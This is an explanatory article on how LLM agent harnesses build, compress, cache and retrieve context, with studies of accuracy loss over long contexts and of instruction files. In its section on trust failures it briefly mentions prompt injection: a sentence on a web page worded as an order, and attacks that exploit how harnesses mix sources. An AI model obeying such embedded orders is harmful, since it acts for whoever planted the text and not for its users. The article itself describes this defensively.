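# Context governance for LLM agents: what to retrieve, compress, order, refresh and trust at each step

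## What an agent's context contains and how each step builds it

Context governance means deciding what text a large language model (LLM) receives, called its context, at each step of a long task. An LLM agent is a program that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools. The model outputs a request, such as to read a file or search the web, and software carries out the request and adds the result to the context for the next call. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the context must include whatever it needs for the next step, including the task itself.

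On a short task, the software can send the model everything. On a long one, the text may outgrow what the model can take, extra text costs money on every later call, and some of what the agent read earlier will no longer be true. Fixed rules in the software or the model itself must then choose what to send.

### Tokens, the loop and the harness

A model works on numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with an integer from the model's vocabulary. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, traces its growth from about 128,000 tokens to a million. Google introduced the million-token window with Gemini 1.5 in 2024 and advertised it as room for over 700,000 words. The limit covers both input and output, so a model whose input fills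 the window has no room left to answer.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends a prompt to the model. If the model's output contains a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, the software runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user with no tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

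The software that does all this is the harness. In *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, Gu (2026) includes in it the tool interface, the control loop, the memory store, the checks on the agent's actions and a "context constructor", which assembles the text for each call. Gu argues that an agent's published score measures the model and harness together, and points to a case where a redesigned interface between agent and computer raised results on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, without a change of model. Gu also concedes that the model's reasoning and the construction of its context are the two hardest parts to tell apart, because a stronger model can make up for a messier context. A context rule that helps one model may therefore do nothing for a better one, which will matter for almost every measurement in this field.

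### One call, part by part

Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a documentation page for its coding agent Claude Code, simulates a session in which a programmer asks the agent to fix a login bug. Once the agent has read four source files, edited two of them and run the tests, the next call contains roughly the following. Anthropic describes the counts as representative, and those in a real project would differ.

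| Part of the context | Illustrative tokens |
|---|---|
| System prompt (the vendor's core instructions) | 4,200 |
| Working directory, operating system and similar facts | 280 |
| Names of add-on tools and descriptions of reusable procedures | 570 |
| The agent's notes from earlier sessions | 680 |
| Instruction files from the user and the project | 2,120 |
| The user's request | 45 |
| Four source files | 6,900 |
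| Results of a text search | 600 |
| Rules that load along with matching files | 670 |
| The model's earlier analysis | 800 |
| The model's edits | 1,000 |
| Reports from an automatic code formatter | 220 |
| Test output | 1,200 |
| Total | 19,285 |

The programmer's request makes up about 0.2% of the total tokens. Roughly 7,850 tokens were in the context before the programmer typed anything, and files, search results and test output account for another 8,700. The add-on tools use few tokens here only because Claude Code lists their names and loads a full definition (what the tool does and which arguments it takes) when the task calls for it. The earlier analysis may not stay in the context. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, recent Claude models keep their previous reasoning by default, while on others the system removes it once the user sends a new message.

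Codex assembles its first prompt in a similar way. OpenAI's server puts its own system message, the tool definitions and the model's basic instructions at the front. The harness then adds a description of which folders the agent may write to, any instructions from the user's configuration, instruction files ordered from general to specific, and the current directory. The user's message comes last. Each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. Codex gives the instruction files and the description of the directory the "user" role, so the role doesn't distinguish them from what the person typed.

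### The history and the context

It helps to separate two things that coincide in a short run. The history is the full record of what has happened. The context is whatever part or version of that record the model gets. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, write this down for agents that answer hard questions by searching. The history H₀ starts with the question, the system prompt and the tool descriptions. Step t then runs as follows:

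1. The harness builds the context from the history so far: Cₜ₋₁ = Render(Hₜ₋₁).
2. The model, given Cₜ₋₁, produces some reasoning rₜ and one or more tool calls aₜ.
3. The environment runs the calls and returns the results oₜ.
4. The history grows by one entry: Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ ∪ {(rₜ, aₜ, oₜ)}.

The history grows with every step, but the context doesn't have to, because Render can be any function. The simplest Render lays out everything in order, so the context grows by about the same amount at each step. The total text sent over the run grows much faster, because every call repeats what came before. If each step adds d tokens, T steps send about dT²/2 tokens in total. At 1,000 tokens a step, the 200th call sends 200,000 tokens, and by then the run has sent about 20 million.

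A different Render might replace every tool result older than five steps with a short placeholder, a rule that Zhang and colleagues tested. Their harness also stores, outside the context, each web page the agent has found, so that the model can reopen a page after its text has been removed. A context policy is therefore a choice of Render plus a choice of what to fetch from outside. The two choices depend on each other because dropping a page is much safer if the agent can get it back.

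Tool results are the obvious thing to shorten. In runs by Zhang and colleagues, they made up over 85% of the tokens on average by the end. Those runs used fairly small models (4 to 35 billion parameters, all from Alibaba's Qwen family) with three search systems on one benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, and search tasks would be expected to accumulate many pages. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) finds the same tendency in real users' sessions with larger models (Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2), where tool results hold the largest share of the tokens and keep growing, though it doesn't give as precise a figure. Tool results are also hard to compress, because they mix prose that can be shortened heavily with file paths and checksums in which one wrong character can spoil a later action.

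*SHERLOC* (2026), a system that locates bugs in programs, is an exception to this pattern. It used an average of 19,500 tokens per run on the model's own reasoning and 9,000 on tool outputs, so a policy that changed only tool results would leave most of that text as it was. The 85% is therefore best read as a figure for search agents, and before designing a policy for another kind of agent, it would help to measure how its tokens are divided.

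### The prompt cache

Processing the same text afresh each of the hundreds of times it is sent would be very expensive. A prompt cache avoids most of this work. While the model processes a prompt, the provider can store the intermediate computation. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same tokens, the provider loads the stored work and processes only what follows. Anthropic's standard charge for a reused token is a tenth of the normal input price, and less on its newest models. By default, a cache entry expires after five minutes without use. Bolin notes that with the cache working, the cost of running the model over a conversation grows linearly with its length instead of quadratically.

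Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that the cache has no separate entries for individual files or passages, so a change at any point forces the provider to recompute everything after it. In the login-bug session, the test output is new, but the roughly 18,000 tokens before it can come from the cache. To save 2,400 tokens, the harness might delete the first source file the agent read. The prompt would then match the cached version only up to the user's request, and about 7,800 tokens of later text would have to be processed again. The deletion would make that call more expensive even though the context is shorter, but it may still save money over many later calls.

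### Where the terms come from

Work on managing a model's context is older than the current terms for it. *MemGPT: Towards LLMs as Operating Systems* (Packer et al., 2023) borrows its approach from operating systems, which keep the data a program is using in a small, fast memory, leave the rest on disk, and move data between the two so that the program can work with more data than the memory holds. MemGPT treats the context window as the fast memory and outside storage as the disk, and gives the model functions for moving text between them. The analogy is still used, but it is imperfect because a language model often reads a full context less reliably than a nearly empty one, whereas a computer reads its memory equally reliably however full it is.

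The term "context engineering" caught on in June 2025. Willison (2025) collected the statements that spread it, from Shopify's chief executive Tobi Lütke and from Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, who described the work as "filling the context window with just the right information for the next step". Willison expected the term to last because people who guess at its meaning will guess about right, while the older term, "prompt engineering", had come to suggest typing things into a chatbot. By late July, *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (Mei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had sorted more than 1,400 papers under the heading, many of which must predate the phrase. In September, Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* stressed that an agent's context has to be selected again before every call, whereas a prompt is written once.

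The term "context governance" followed in 2026, with two meanings. Gu uses it for all the choices about what to retrieve, compress, order, refresh, trust and keep active at each step. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) uses it more narrowly, for a guarantee that the documents an agent consumes are approved, current, attributable and open to later audit. The paper motivates this with a hypothetical case in which a purchasing agent approves a vendor under a risk policy that the company had replaced long before, because the archived version was in the same search index as the live one. The broad sense covers most of the narrow one, since whether a document is current is a matter of refreshing and whether anyone approved it is a matter of trust, but the narrow sense also requires a record.

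### Five decisions and how they go wrong

Keeping text active is the reverse of compressing it, so Gu's list comes down to five decisions.

Retrieval goes wrong when the harness brings in text that doesn't belong to the task. Breunig switches off the memory feature in chatbots because the model mixes its notes about work with its notes about a project with Breunig's son. Compression can remove something that still matters. When Claude Code replaces a long conversation with a summary, the rules that loaded with particular files (670 tokens in the login-bug session) are lost until the agent reads a matching file again.

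A badly ordered context can waste computation even when its content is correct. An early version of Codex listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order. Tool definitions come near the start of the prompt, so each time the order changed, almost nothing after them could be reused from the cache.

An outage at Amazon shows what can happen when context is not refreshed. In March 2026 the company said that an engineer involved in one of its recent outages had followed inaccurate advice, which an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that an internal document had initially listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them. The wiki page had presumably been correct once, and selecting pages for their relevance to a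 question does not prevent an agent from using outdated ones.

Trust fails when text gets more authority than its source deserves. A web page can contain a sentence worded as an order, and the model receives it as tokens like any others. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) describes attacks that exploit how harnesses combine sources with different roles and scopes.

Decisions about what to retrieve, compress, order, refresh and trust can't be made one at a time. When the working directory changes in the middle of a Codex session, the harness appends a new message instead of editing the earlier one that named the old directory, because an edit would invalidate the cache from that point on. This preserves the cache, but the context now contains two statements about the current directory, one of them false, and the model can tell which is true only from their positions.

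## How longer context can lower accuracy

Tests in 2025 found that models made more mistakes as their contexts grew, often long before the window was full. When windows reached a million tokens, many developers had hoped to put everything in the context and rely on the model to use the relevant parts, as Breunig recalls. They would still have had reason to select text to limit cost and exclude outdated material, but not to improve accuracy. Newer models do much better on some of the 2025 tests and only somewhat better on others, so it matters what exactly goes wrong.

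Breunig (2025), in *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*, gave names to four failures, which roughly match four causes of harm.

| Cause | Breunig's name | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| The length of the input itself | Distraction | Leans on the long context and neglects what it learned in training |
| Irrelevant text, above all text that resembles the answer | Confusion | Uses material that has no bearing on the task |
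| An error that stays in the context | Poisoning | Refers back to the error again and again |
| Statements that contradict one another | Clash | Works from information that conflicts with other information |

The match is loosest in the first row. Breunig's main example of distraction is an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once its context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens. Google called that observation anecdotal. Longer input may encourage this repetition, but length alone can also make a model get a simple sum wrong, which is easier to test.

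### Length alone

A fair test of length has to rule out the possibility that the model never found the relevant passage. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, split short problems into the evidence (the facts needed to solve them) and the question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. The evidence stayed in one piece at the start, where models find it most easily. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and gave credit only for an exact match.

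Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens with essays as filler, about as many as without the filler. But its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. On an easier task, adding three variables from a list of 50, its accuracy fell 59 points from 96% with only about 7,000 tokens of filler.

Du and colleagues then replaced the filler essays with blank space, and Llama's score on the addition task still fell by 48 points. Finally, they masked the filler, which blocked the model's attention to it. Attention is how a model draws on other tokens while processing one. The model now worked from the same evidence and question as in the short version, but they were further apart. With 30,000 masked tokens, its score fell from 97% to 47% on addition and from 57.3% to 7.3% on writing short programs. Oddly, masking hurt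 the programming task more than blank space did.

Larger commercial models lost far less accuracy. With blank space as filler, GPT-4o added perfectly at every length and lost between 1 and 7 points on the other tasks at 30,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.0 improved on school arithmetic. Claude lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions, but the published rows for two of its four tasks are identical, and the text and the table name different versions of the model, which makes that number doubtful. The study's headline range, a loss of 13.9% to 85%, describes the two small open models much better than it does GPT-4o or Gemini.

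Small models don't necessarily degrade this way either. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) includes a pilot that applied the same protocol to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. Its rate of arithmetic failures stayed within four points with up to 63,000 tokens of number-free prose as padding. The pilot covered only one model on one kind of task, with reasoning set to low.

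Du and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant evidence, then solves the problem in a fresh, short prompt that contains only the recitation and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original prompt, this raised the school arithmetic score of the other small model, Mistral 7B, from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on RULER, a standard long-context test. The method depends on the model finding the right passage, which is usually harder in real work than in an experiment that puts the passage at the start.

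### Irrelevant text that resembles the answer

Filler such as essays or blank space is unrelated to the question, but an agent's context is worse because its search results and files were included for their resemblance to what the agent was looking for.

In *Context Rot* (July 2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested how 18 models handle longer inputs. They work at Chroma, which makes retrieval software and so has an interest in the result. Their basic test hides one sentence, the needle, in a long collection of essays or scientific papers and asks the model about it. They kept the needle and question the same while varying the length of the surrounding text and the needle's position, using eight lengths and eleven positions. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the needle and question were less similar in meaning, although the better models answered even these questions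 well when the text was short. The needle's position made no notable difference, unlike in several other tests.

The next experiment added distractors, which are sentences on the same subject that don't answer the question. For example, one question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate (write every week), and a distractor gave the best advice from a college professor (write every day). One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. When they failed, Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a wrong answer with confidence. An agent can search again if it gets no answer, but it may act on a wrong one.

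When Hong and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text so that it no longer made sense as prose, all 18 models did better. The researchers offer no firm explanation, and this result alone doesn't justify shuffling an agent's files. But it is evidence against the idea that a model ignores irrelevant text more easily when the text is well organized.

The study's most realistic test used 306 questions about long chat histories. Each model answered once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Letting the models reason first raised both scores but did not eliminate the difference. The comparison does not separate the effect of length from the difficulty of finding the relevant passages. It also overstates the benefit of selection, because a person helped pick the 300 tokens,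 and a real harness will sometimes pick the wrong ones.

Tool definitions can also lower accuracy. Breunig describes a test in which a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B failed a request when given 46 tools but succeeded with 19, even though all 46 fitted easily in its context window. In mid-2025, every model on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, did worse with several tools than with one. Breunig noted at the time that large models, especially reasoning models, were getting better at ignoring irrelevant context.

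### An error that stays in the context

An agent writes much of its own context, so a mistake at one step becomes input to the steps after it. Breunig's favourite case comes from Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). An independent developer, Joel Zhang, had built a harness in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue. In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In the 2004 remakes the guard wants tea, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini had presumably learned about both versions in training. Several times it concluded that it needed the tea, and it spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

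False beliefs could persist in several parts of the harness. The model kept a list of goals, and every 100 turns it replaced its record of actions with a summary. Every 1,000 turns, the harness compressed the summaries again. In the worst cases, which Google's researchers call "context poisoning", misinformation about the game spread through the goals and the summary and took a very long time to undo. A second copy of Gemini reviewed the play every 25 turns and was supposed to point out hallucinations. But it saw the same context as the player, and the researchers list this reviewer among the causes of these fixations.

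The model got the idea of the tea from training, so a cleaner context could have shortened the search but might not have prevented it. The prompt for a second run included instructions to act as a complete newcomer and disregard prior knowledge of the game. In that run the model avoided several such errors, but it may also have ignored some knowledge that would have helped.

A game shows that this can happen but not how much the error itself matters, because the context was also getting longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the two. Their task needs no planning and no outside knowledge:

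1. The context contains a dictionary that gives each of a set of common words a whole number between −99 and 99.
2. Each turn supplies one word.
3. The model looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

In one study, almost every model got the first turn right. When the models answered without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history in which they controlled the share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, which shows the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it, but models that reasoned before answering were unaffected.

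Most current agents reason before acting, so they should copy their own errors less than these models did. A false goal may still be harder to correct than a false total. A model can recompute a sum from the dictionary, but if the summary wrongly records that the guard wants tea, the context may contain nothing that contradicts it.

Long runs also fail for a reason that has nothing to do with context. Suppose that each step succeeds with the same probability p and that one error ruins the task. The number of steps at which the chance of success has fallen to s is then

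H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Even if accuracy per step stays constant, an agent is less likely to complete a longer task without an error. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of getting every step right drops to about half after 69 steps, and at 99.9% after 693. A falling success rate over a long task is therefore weak evidence of a context problem.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) argues that the number of steps explains most of the decline. Nine models, most of them old or small by 2026 standards, carried out the same operations in three ways: one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, and all in a single prompt. Success fell fastest with the shortened history, where each doubling of the number of steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69, compared with 0.44 with the full history. This is good evidence that cutting the context can reduce success, but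 weaker evidence that length is harmless, because shortening the history also removed the models' record of their own earlier work.

### Statements that contradict one another

Breunig bases his account of context clash on an experiment by researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce, who split complete prompts from several benchmarks across multiple messages. Scores fell by 39% on average, and the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 98.1 to 64.1.

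The messages didn't contradict each other, however. The models answered before they had all the information, and those early answers stayed in the conversation and influenced the final one. That looks at least as much like poisoning, and Breunig himself calls it confusion in his explanation. The four names are useful for describing the symptoms of a failed run, but the causes overlap, and this experiment didn't measure how much harm a true contradiction does. When an old and a new version of the same fact conflict, the agent also has to work out which one still holds.

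### Proposed mechanisms

Anthropic has suggested several reasons why accuracy falls with length. In a standard language model, every token can attend to every other, so n tokens form n² pairs, or ten billion pairs at 100,000 tokens. Each token's attention weights add up to one, so as the number of tokens grows, less weight may be left for those that matter. Anthropic calls this a limited "attention budget". Models are also trained on more short texts than long ones, so they get less practice with connections across a long input. Some models handle long inputs by scaling the position numbers down to the range used in training, which makes the order of the tokens slightly less clear. Anthropic expects these effects to cause a gradual decline rather than a sudden failure at some length, but it doesn't support any of them with an experiment.

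When Du and colleagues masked the filler so that it received no attention, accuracy still fell, so a shortage of attention can't explain those losses. The greater distance between evidence and question might, and Du and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes such losses to a positional bias learned in training. But when they put all the blank space first and the evidence right beside the question, so that the distance no longer grew, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. Neither explanation accounts for both results, so more than one mechanism is probably at work, at least in these two models. The commercial models have no comparable result because masking requires access to a model's internals.

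Self-conditioning has firmer support in one respect, because Sinha and colleagues changed the share of errors directly and measured the effect on accuracy. Their explanation, still a hypothesis, is that a model trained to predict the likely next token will tend to continue a text full of errors with another error.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that blocks of text inserted into the context did far more damage to a counter that the model wrote out and read back at every step than to the model's work on the current item. An agent might therefore handle each new file well but lose track of how many it has checked.

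### Results for late-2026 models

MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) is a demanding test of long context. The model is given a very long conversation containing several similar requests, for instance for poems about penguins, and has to reproduce its reply to a particular one. The version with eight such requests combines extreme length with text that closely resembles the answer. The scores below come from *Long Context Benchmarks*, a March 2026 survey, and *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement.

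| Model | Length in tokens | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% | OpenAI |

Scores from different companies are only roughly comparable, because context lengths and test conditions differ. OpenAI's own models improved from 36.6% to 96.3% in about six months, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. Willison (2026) commented in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems with long context.

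Combining many passages seems to be harder than finding the right one among similar ones. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), frontier models have largely saturated RULER but not OOLONG, which joins many small classification items into one long document and asks questions about them as a group. No single passage contains the answer. On Graphwalks, where the model must trace connections through a large network, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview and 45.4% for GPT-5.5 at lengths above 128,000 tokens. Longer inputs on Graphwalks also contain bigger networks, as Hong and colleagues point out, so not all of the shortfall is due to length.

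Progress also varies by model. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested two recent open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, on questions that require finding or connecting facts in a long text. Both lost accuracy as the text grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, a length an agent can reach by reading a few files. A team that chooses such a model for its price can't assume that GPT-6 Astra's results apply to it.

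There is now direct evidence that a long context need not lower accuracy for the strongest models. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) tested seven current models in long coding sessions, with and without tools for shortening their own context. Without the tools, the context grew to between 230,000 and 430,000 tokens, but the models still recalled almost all the facts planted earlier. Most scored about the same with and without the tools. GPT-6 Astra did slightly better without trimming, completing 76 of 80 linked programming steps, compared with 71 when it trimmed.

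On harder tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher when they trimmed their context, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 11% lower. Each condition had only three sessions, so small differences between conditions mean little. But a context of 300,000 tokens clearly didn't severely impair these models, and the limits people estimated in 2025 no longer apply to them. Breunig's article cites a limit of about 32,000 tokens, where Databricks researchers saw Llama 3.1 405B's performance begin to decline.

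## Choosing what to retrieve and when

Even if a model handles 300,000 tokens well, a company's code and documents can run to many times that amount, so the agent still has to choose what to retrieve.

### Loading first or searching on the way

In the older design, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection once, before the model starts work, using the request as the query. It puts the best-matching passages in the prompt. In the newer design, the agent starts with the request and some tools for searching and reading, and fetches text as needed. Anthropic calls this "just in time" context. The agent keeps short references, such as file paths, links and stored queries, and loads what they point to only when necessary. A path can be informative even if the agent doesn't open the file. For example, a file called test_utils.py in a folder of tests probably has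 a different purpose from one with the same name among the core logic.

Loading material before the agent starts is faster, because one search replaces several model calls, and it works even if the model searches badly. But the software has to select the material from the request alone, before it is clear what the task will need, and it usually depends on an index that someone must rebuild when the files change. An agent that searches as it works can follow up what it finds, though it may also fill its context with results that turn out not to help. Claude Code combines the two approaches by loading instruction files at the start and searching for the rest. Anthropic thinks such a hybrid may suit law and finance better, where the material changes less.

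Makers of coding agents have mostly chosen searching. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, examined the source code of eleven harnesses as of July 2026, including Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None of them searched code by embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. They relied on text search, file-name patterns and parsers that pick out the functions in a file. This agreement isn't a measurement, however. Early versions of Claude Code had a retrieval index, and its engineers dropped it on the strength of their own experience, as He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?*

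### How search methods score a passage

| Method | What goes in | How it scores candidates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct file search, usually with the command grep | A string or pattern | A line matches or doesn't; some tools also count matches | Text that puts the same thing in other words |
| BM25 | A list of words | Shared words, weighted by rarity | Text that puts the same thing in other words |
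| Embedding search | A question or description | Closeness of two lists of numbers | Exact names and codes; it also returns text on the right topic that doesn't answer |
| Hybrid search | Both kinds of query | Combined positions in the two rankings | Passages that both methods rank low |
| Reranking | The query and each top candidate | A model reads the two together and grades the match | Anything the first search left out |

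BM25 is the standard formula for keyword search. For a query Q and a document D,

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) · f(q, D) · (k₁ + 1) / [f(q, D) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |D| / L)],

where the sum runs over the words q in the query, f(q, D) is the number of times q occurs in D, |D| is the document's length and L is the average length. IDF(q) is large for words that few documents contain. The constants k₁ and b are typically about 1.2 and 0.75. A rare word therefore counts for more than a common one, the tenth occurrence of a word adds less than the second, and a long document gains little from simply containing more words.

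In embedding search, a model turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers), so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software does the same with the query and returns the passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction. A search for "login" can find code that only says "authenticate", which grep and BM25 would miss. Hybrid search often merges the keyword and embedding rankings by scoring each passage as the sum of 1/(k + rank) across both, with k commonly set to 60. This formula uses only ranks, so the two methods' raw scores need not be comparable. None of these scores reflects whether a passage is still true or whether its source is honest.

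*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi et al., 2026) compared grep with embedding search inside agents, using 116 questions about long chat histories, five models and four harnesses. When the search results went straight into the context, grep scored higher in all ten pairings of model and harness, by 1.7 to 23.3 points.

A second experiment in the same paper makes this much less convincing. It varied the length of the histories, and at full length embedding search won five of nine pairings. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, searching with grep, scored 55.2% in the first experiment and 81.9% in the second, under what appears to be the same setup. The researchers' own harness, Chronos, also put 15 passages from embedding search into the context before the agent began, apparently even in the runs labelled grep-only. Many of the questions are about exact dates, counts or preferences, which suits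 grep.

The harness mattered as much as the search method. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep scored 93.1% in Chronos and 76.7% in Claude Code. GPT-5.4's score in Codex fell from 93.1% to 55.2% when the harness wrote the results to a file that the agent had to open. So grep looks like a reasonable default where the agent can guess a word in the answer, but a team that tests search methods without testing how the results reach the model could easily pick the wrong one.

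### How an agent searches and when it stops

In a fixed pipeline, software may use a model to improve the query, but it does so before anyone has seen a result. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) contrasts this with agentic retrieval, where the amount of searching adapts to the difficulty of the query. A typical search runs like this:

1. The model reads the task and outputs either an answer or a search request. Usually no separate rule decides between them, so the choice depends on the model's training and its instructions.
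2. It picks search terms. Codex, in logs that He and colleagues inspected, searched for the people and things named in the question and read only the passages that matched.
3. If the results are poor, it tries a synonym, a narrower folder or a term it has just seen in one of the results.
4. It stops when it outputs an answer or an edit instead of another search, or when it reaches the harness's limit on steps.

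Developers can also train the first decision. *From Intent to Improvement* (2026) cites Search-R1, a system that learned when to call a search engine while reasoning. According to the same paper, giving the model direct control of the search tools makes errors hard to trace and runs hard to repeat. The paper's own system for finding datasets uses the model only to interpret meaning, and ordinary code does the filtering and scoring. This design is less flexible, but its results and costs are predictable.

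It is hard for an agent to know when to stop searching because it can't tell what it has missed. When Sen and colleagues broke down the grep results in Chronos, questions requiring facts from several conversations were the weakest category for four of the five models, with scores between 69% and 84%. All five models scored above 92% on questions about something the assistant had said in a single conversation. An agent can stop once it finds the one passage that contains the answer, but if it has to count how many times something happened, it can't be sure that it has found every instance.

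### Tool definitions and skills

An agent also has to find its tools. Many of them reach it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services, and each comes with a definition that can take hundreds of tokens. If τᵢ is the length of the definition of tool i, then sending all N definitions on each of K calls takes

K · (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N)

tokens. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) works this out for a company with 120 tools of 395 tokens each. Over 30 calls, the definitions come to about 1.42 million tokens. The bill is smaller than that suggests if the definitions stay in the prompt cache. With reused tokens at a tenth of the price, they would cost about as much as 185,000 fresh tokens.

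Several harnesses now make tool definitions searchable. Codex defers loading MCP tools by default and gives the model a search tool that ranks them with BM25. Hermes, an open-source agent, does this only when the definitions would fill more than 10% of the context window. OpenDev, the agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), lets the model ask for tool names alone, names with short descriptions, or full definitions. Barbaste and colleagues found that a similarly named setting in Mistral's coding agent only delays the connection to the tools and leaves every definition in the prompt.

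Showing an agent fewer tools saves tokens, but it doesn't necessarily help the agent choose better tools. It may help a weak model, since the Llama model failed with 46 tools and succeeded with 19. But an agent that can't see a tool will search for it only if it suspects the tool exists.

Skills apply the same idea to instructions. A skill is a folder with guidance and reference files for one kind of job. Only a short description stays in the context. When a task fits the description, the agent opens the main file, SKILL.md, which points to the others. Developers call this progressive disclosure. Nine of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined support skills.

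He and colleagues tested it by turning novels into skills and asking agents questions about them. They split each book into chapters, or into fixed-size pieces if it had none, and had a model describe each piece. In the one-level version, the agent saw a description of the book and opened an index of the pieces when it needed one. In the two-level version, every piece was a separate skill, so all the descriptions were always in the context. In a third group of runs, the agent had only the book's plain text and the harness's search tools.

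With a single book, the index made almost no difference to Codex running GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 0.74 on English open questions with the plain text and 0.75 with the index. With 20 books, it scored 0.26 with the plain text, 0.46 with the one-level index and 0.27 with the two-level index. In another harness, Pi, the two-level index cut multiple-choice accuracy on a single book from 0.91 to 0.64. The two-level index probably does worse because it refills the context with the descriptions that the method is meant to keep out.

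A prepared index therefore seems to help once a collection is too big for the agent to navigate on its own. However, on Chinese questions about 20 books, Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.50 with the plain text and 0.40 with the one-level index, a difference within the noise. The models were small and the books were all novels, so the collection size at which an index starts to help may be quite different for a large codebase.

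### Instruction files and notes

More than 60,000 public code repositories now include a file of instructions for agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of each session. Vendors recommend these files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether they help, using 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 new ones from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written such a file. Four coding agents attempted the tasks with no file, with a model-written file and, for the new tasks, with the developers' own file.

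| | Change in success | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written file, SWE-bench | −0.5% | +20% |
| Model-written file, new tasks | −2% | +23% |
| Developers' file, new tasks | +2.4% | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, although agents did significantly better with the developers' files than with the model-written ones. The agents acted on the instructions. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. But the repository overviews in most instruction files did not help agents reach the relevant code any sooner. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, partly because it searched for the instruction file, which was already in its context.

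Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result on efficiency in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They had Codex recreate 124 small code changes with and without an AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median running time was 29% shorter and the median output 17% shorter, while the median input hardly changed. They did not test whether the code was correct and kept only changes of up to 100 lines. Both studies ran Codex with a version of GPT-5.2, so the model is unlikely to explain the disagreement, but the difference in tasks might.

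*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) agrees with Gloaguen and colleagues on correctness. It found no gain in three Python repositories, though its sample could rule out only gains larger than about 10 to 15 points. One way of supplying the file reduced needless runs of the full test suite. Rules the agent couldn't have guessed, such as which package manager to use, are probably worth including. Descriptions of the folder layout are mostly unnecessary because the agent can inspect the folders itself.

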